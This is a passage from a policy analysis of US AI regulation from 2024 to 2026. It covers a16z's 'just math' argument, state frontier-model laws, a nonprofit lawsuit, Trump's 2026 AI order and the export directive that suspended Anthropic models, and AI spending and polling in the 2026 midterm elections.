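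In October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that hurt startups. Critics like Emily Bender also make the related accusation that warnings are a form of advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds as if it must be very good at everyday tasks like writing emails.

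Both charges have some merit. Rules often cost small companies more, relative to their size, than big ones, and in May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is both a warning and a boast. A pause also favors whichever company is ahead when it begins, and Anthropic called for its global pause within days of announcing on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus (Anthropic, 2026).

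The warnings didn't put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November for $81.3 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). But this doesn't show how investors read the warnings. They may have taken them as proof of a powerful product, skipped them as boilerplate, or believed them but reasoned that human extinction would make their choice of shares irrelevant.

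The record on legislation fits the theory of regulatory capture poorly. If SB 1047 had protected the largest AI companies, they would probably have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it and even Anthropic's support was lukewarm. When Sacks attacked Anthropic, Amodei replied that it sells to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by damaging them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies. Altman's proposal for a licensing agency was a much better example of what Andreessen feared, and Andreessen was right to be suspicious of it.

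The advertising theory doesn't easily explain why people other than the companies also give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio is a professor. Employees of several laboratories supported SB 1047 when their employers didn't. The theory also predicts that Anthropic would have warned loudest when it had shares to sell. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic instead toned the danger down to sound like a normal company. Before the offering, the website The State of AI had predicted that the company would put the risk of extinction into more conventional legal language. Anthropic did so only partially, since it still used the word "existential".

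Even if a company were clearly a bootlegger, supporting a law because it would profit from it, that would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Yandle's theory explains who gains from a law and doesn't address whether the Baptists were right about drink. It also applies to a16z, which gains if there is no law. A better way to test for regulatory capture is to read the proposed rule and see whether it would burden the companies that support it or only their competitors.

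### The lawsuit of November 2026

The warnings have now become a legal problem for the companies that gave them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026).

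Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the complaint cites both reports of cyberattacks and other harm by AI systems and the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. The plaintiffs write that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable". They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

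The suit faces serious obstacles. No statute plainly forbids building a superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to show that doing so breaks some other law or is unfair. The law they are suing under also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test by spending its own resources to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits. A judge might still think the legislature should decide whether to halt an entire industry.

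The executives' warnings make it hard for their companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, and courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. The warnings are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but that is his guess, and nobody has a way to measure the probability.

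If the suit succeeds, companies may learn to keep such guesses to themselves. A developer that has called its models databases gives a plaintiff less to quote than one that has called them a threat to humanity, although the models may be equally dangerous. Securities law discourages this silence, but only for companies that sell shares to the public. Other companies would face less legal risk by saying nothing, unless a law required them to test their models and disclose the results.

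## Has the argument moved legislators and voters?

Playing down a model's abilities may help a developer in court, but a16z mainly used its argument to stop laws. The firm and its allies have had several more chances to do so since the veto of SB 1047. It is hard to tell what the argument achieved, because a veto or a vote does not by itself show which argument persuaded politicians. The firm and its allies also had a great deal of money and easy access to officials, and they cited the race with China and the needs of startups as well.

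The reasons people gave at the time are better evidence, especially what a law's opponents chose to say when they most wanted to win. It also helps to look at cases where the argument conflicted with the industry's interests.

### Five tests since the veto

| Measure | Models or uses? | What the industry's side argued |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025 | Would have blocked state laws on both | Fifty sets of rules would slow companies down and help China |
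| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Models | States should not govern a national market, and startups would suffer |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Aimed at state laws on both | The country needs one national framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Models | A patchwork of state laws would help China |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Models | AI super PACs were demanding one national law instead of state laws |

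In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Andreessen and Sam Altman supported the idea. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him on a five-year version, then withdrew her support because she thought it would leave children and musicians without protection. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It was a heavy defeat, though the margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed.

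The principle that the law should regulate uses of AI and not its development was a reason to oppose part of the moratorium. The bill exempted general laws, such as those against fraud, but it would have blocked a state law written specifically against a harmful use of AI, such as in hiring. Only the complaint about fifty sets of rules justified blocking that kind of law.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the meantime, the academics he had appointed at the time of the veto had recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work. SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or require an outside audit. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, gave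 the law some credit for considering startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. He thought its greatest danger was that states, rather than the federal government, would take the lead.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump had ordered his administration to fight such laws. She had first negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that Andreessen and Horowitz help to fund, had attacked the bill in November as part of a patchwork that would help China win. (A super PAC may spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.)

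Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law revived one of the duties that a16z had fought in California, where SB 1047 would also have required such audits. In the month the governor signed SB 315, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the central demand of the industry's super PACs was a single national framework.

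All three states therefore rejected a16z's main request, which was not to regulate model development. The concern for startups more plausibly influenced the laws, since the revenue tests in California and New York spare small companies. But it may not be the reason for those tests, because Wiener had already tried to spare small companies in SB 1047.

### From mathematics to one national standard

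Trump's December 2025 order directed the attorney general to sue over state laws that threaten America's "global AI dominance", and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that did not comply, The Daily Upside reported. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order had to rely on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding.

The Justice Department later joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law addresses discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It puts some duties on developers but mostly regulates how people use AI. The government's decision to join the suit therefore seems inconsistent with wanting to protect the development of models while letting states police their use.

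Six days after Trump's order, a16z published its own plan for Congress. The firm wrote that Congress "should take the lead in regulating model development", while states should enforce their laws against harmful uses. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* likewise gives the federal government responsibility for laws on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models". Regulating model development is hard to reconcile with the firm's earlier policy, the core of which Perault had described as "regulate use, do not regulate development".

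The two positions are consistent if "taking the lead" mostly means blocking state regulation and then doing very little. That reading fits a16z's proposal that developers disclose a few basic facts. But the firm has still given up the principle, because if regulating a model amounts to regulating mathematics, the objection applies to Congress as much as to California.

The "just math" argument gave way to calls for one national standard, but the shift was less sharp than it may seem. Ramaswamy's letter on SB 1047 had already relied on commerce between states instead of mathematics, and Horowitz was still using the mathematics argument in February 2026.

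The distinction between development and use has had more success in Congress. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, it would block state laws on model development for three years, and the block would then expire unless Congress renewed it. The block roughly follows the line a16z had proposed and is narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

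The firm may not deserve all the credit, since anyone worried about conflicting state laws might make the same distinction. The draft uses the distinction to decide which government regulates models, whereas Midha used it in 2024 to argue that no government should.

Congress was slow to act on any of these ideas. The White House had published its own outline for a national law in March, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* pointed out that the outline asked for no transparency, safety testing or whistleblower protection at the leading AI companies. More than 250 state lawmakers opposed overriding state laws before Congress had passed real protections, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). That commentary, published in August, complained about how much effort Washington was spending on the question.

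In Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), *The State of American AI Policy*, a16z gives China's rapid progress as one reason Washington became friendlier to AI companies after 2024, moving from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". McCune used the same argument on another of the firm's podcasts that autumn, saying that regulating AI the way America regulates nuclear power would mean losing to China, "full stop".

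According to a16z, Perault said on that podcast that "99.9% of people we talk to" think the firm wants no regulation. He was exaggerating, but he talks to legislators for a living, and his remark is direct testimony that the distinction between regulating use and regulating development had not reached many of them. He was more encouraged by opinion on licensing, saying that not many people still thought developers should need the government's permission to build a model.

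### What did the Trump administration do about AI models in 2026?

Eight months later, several of Trump's critics thought he had introduced something close to a licence. He had postponed signing an order on the most advanced models, planned for 21 May 2026, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and technology industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with a model before its release. The final order, which Trump signed on 2 June, reduced this to 30 days.

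The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a three-step process. First, officials develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can attack computers. Next, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for developing or releasing a model.

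The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is the kind of enforcement a16z recommends. The testing also resembles a16z's proposal for a federal office to measure dangerous abilities. But a16z wanted that office to consult independent experts, whereas the NSA's tests are secret. The tests do measure what a model can do, which critics of compute thresholds had long asked for. Developers have to ask whether Trump's order covers their models, whereas they could work that out for SB 1047 by reading the bill.

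On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States, and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

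Anthropic's account is one party's version. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government has not published the directive, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued it. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

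Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says this was the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed list. On 26 June officials allowed Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 companies. The newsletter *The Government Flips The Switch* dates the end of the episode to 30 June.

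Whether this was a reversal depends on whether one judges the order or what came after it. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a major change. Two days later, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) disagreed, because Section 3(c) had ruled out a licensing agency for AI like the one for drugs. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* went further and took the softer wording as a sign of how much influence technology executives had over the White House. The text of the order supports the NYU Stern and CSIS readings.

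The directive and the pressure on OpenAI are much harder to reconcile with a hands-off policy. Adam Thierer, a libertarian who usually opposes AI regulation, concluded that the vetting was "not voluntary at all", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Dean Ball, who had written the administration's AI Action Plan, called the vetting a de facto licensing regime in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but he also said the government's concerns were legitimate.

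The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration then decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had warned that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Under Biden, a16z had said it feared roughly this outcome, with a few large companies settling the rules with the government and startups hearing about them later. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) still called the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*.

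In public, a16z's founders reacted mildly, in contrast to how Andreessen had described his meeting with Biden's officials. Masnick wrote on 29 June that there had been "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz, and that he could find no sign that they regretted supporting Trump. Around the time of the directive, Andreessen posted a long satire about AI regulation on X. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that relied on another outlet's report, the satire mocked the arguments for and against regulation and reached no single conclusion.

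Masnick thinks the founders only ever wanted access to power. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) gives this some support. It reported in February that senior White House officials regularly called McCune before anyone else outside government when considering moves on AI. But a firm with that kind of access would probably complain in private, and other companies had reason to keep quiet too. An adviser to several leading developers told Politico that the developers were "walking on eggshells", afraid that pushing too hard would bring export controls on their own models.

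Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026), said the government was restricting mathematics. He compared the directive with the old controls on encryption, which he said collapsed "because math does not stop at customs". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since Anthropic had not released either model's weights and could switch both models off within hours.

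Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the Commerce Department under Biden, blamed the confusion on people who had dismissed the risks. He told Politico that because of them, the government had not prepared or hired any experts. He has an obvious reason to criticise Trump's officials, but he may well be right. A government that expects models to stay harmless has little reason to write rules for dangerous ones, so it has to improvise when a model alarms officials.

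### The 2026 midterm elections

The November 2026 general election was the first in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the fullest summary. Kate Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, the sister organisation of a fund that invests in technology for progressive campaigns. She takes her spending figures from a tracker by Transformer, an AI publication whose parent organisation gets some of its money from funders worried about AI's dangers. The tracker uses the campaigns' official filings.

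By this count, groups that favour light regulation had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, and groups that favour stricter rules had spent $44.4 million. Gage divides those who favour stricter rules into people who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic and populists who object mainly to the companies' power. The numbers in the table refer to House districts.

| Network | Main donors | Results in November |
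|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost the South Carolina Senate race, Montana 1 and North Carolina 1; won Florida 25 and some safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit | Its Democrats won Colorado 8, Ohio 7, Pennsylvania 7 and California 11; its Republicans lost Texas 9, Texas 35, Alabama 2 and Florida 25 but won in Nebraska |
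| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Employees of AI companies, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All the candidates they opposed lost |

The $27.9 million covers only what the groups reported spending for or against particular candidates. Leading the Future's three largest donations total $75 million, and Gage says the network finished with more than $20 million, so it probably spent a good deal that this figure leaves out. Not all of Anthropic's money went to campaigning, since Stan reports that the company restricted its gift to educating people about policy. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that a16z and its founders spent $115 million on the midterms, but doesn't show how much of that related to AI.

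The results are weak evidence that voters rejected a16z's views, even though Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won California 11 and will take the seat that Nancy Pelosi held when she opposed his bill. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, which alone would explain nearly everything in the table. The three Leading the Future candidates who lost were Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while four of its five Republicans lost.

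The populists' perfect record has the same weakness. Their two groups list 11 defeated targets, but both lists include Jon Husted of Ohio, so they opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The closest to a direct contest was Florida 25, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican. Moskowitz won, but the wave could explain his win as well as anything about AI could.

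Voters may not have heard much about AI models either. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, with an advertisement about his former employer's work for immigration enforcement. The group would presumably have used the "just math" argument if it had thought the argument would win votes.

In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites from Politico, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combines AI with data centres, and the answers do not show which side these voters were on. The evidence is clearer on data centres alone, since voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise, without having any opinion on whether a model is a neutral tool.

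### Does the wording change people's minds?

Two polls on SB 1047 from August 2024 show how much support for a bill can depend on how it is described. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. About 65% supported it and 25% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described companies leaving the state, a new state agency and heavy fines on small startups. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

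The pollsters questioned different people and changed many things at once, so this was not an experiment, and both descriptions were slanted. The Chamber's wording is still informative, because the Chamber was trying to make the bill unpopular and chose to mention startups, bureaucrats and lost business rather than mathematics.

For *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues gave people descriptions of decision-making systems and varied the term used for the system. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term changed how complex people thought a system was and how they judged it, including how much they trusted it. Calling a model a program may well affect how people see it, but the researchers did not measure support for regulation.

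*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harms or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. People who worry about AI may still not support a law to regulate it. To test a16z's slogans directly, a researcher would have to describe the same bill to randomly chosen groups as a limit on mathematics, a rule about a tool or a precaution against a danger, and ask each group whether it should pass.
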